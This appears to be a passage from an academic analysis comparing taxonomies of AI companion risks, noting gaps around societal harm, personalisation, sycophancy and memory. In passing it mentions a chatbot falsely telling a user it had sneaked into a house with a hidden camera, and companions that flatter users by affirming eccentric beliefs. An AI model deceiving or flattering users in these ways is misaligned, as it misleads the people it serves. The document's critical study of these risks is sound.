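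The taxonomies of companions largely omit harm to society. Even the "social" harms in the Taxonomy of Relational Risks concern one person's social life. Knox and colleagues give the most attention to society. They suggest that companions with similar personalities could make people more alike, while agreeable ones could confirm each user in eccentric beliefs, and they doubt that the two effects would cancel out. They also count unequal well-being as a harm, though none of the traits they list concerns who can get a companion. The omissions are reasonable, because nobody could detect job losses or a divided electorate by studying conversations with Replika. They matter only if a company treats one of these lists as a complete account of the harm its product might do.

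Two taxonomies marked "yes" for the same risk may also define it differently. Under privacy, Zhang and colleagues include a chatbot that told its user it had sneaked into someone's house and used a hidden camera. Slattery and colleagues mean systems that leak personal data or infer it without consent. A companion chatbot could do well on Zhang and colleagues' measure and still mishandle personal data.

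General frameworks cover harms to society much better. More than three quarters of the documents in the repository discuss socioeconomic or environmental harm, although the average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. But general frameworks rarely single out personalisation. Only one of the 24 subdomain definitions mentions it, in describing highly personalised misinformation that creates filter bubbles. The one item on Gabriel and colleagues' list that mentions personalisation is also about misinformation, so neither description would cover assistants that gave opposing voters different but accurate facts. None of the 24 definitions mentions sycophancy, so a reader looking for it in the repository would have to search under false information or over-reliance.

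The repository is an imperfect check. Slattery and colleagues excluded frameworks that covered only one category of risk or a very specific tool, which probably rules out most taxonomies of AI companion risks. A risk missing from the repository is therefore missing from general frameworks, but researchers may still have studied it. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. The number of frameworks that include a risk also doesn't measure how likely or serious it is.

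Slattery and colleagues also classify each risk by three questions about its cause: whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. In Marta's case, a coder would probably answer that the AI system caused the harm unintentionally and after release. The answers would be the same if the assistant had no memory and Marta had told it about the birthday again in May. To separate the two cases, the repository would need a fourth question about whether the harm depended on data the system held about the user.
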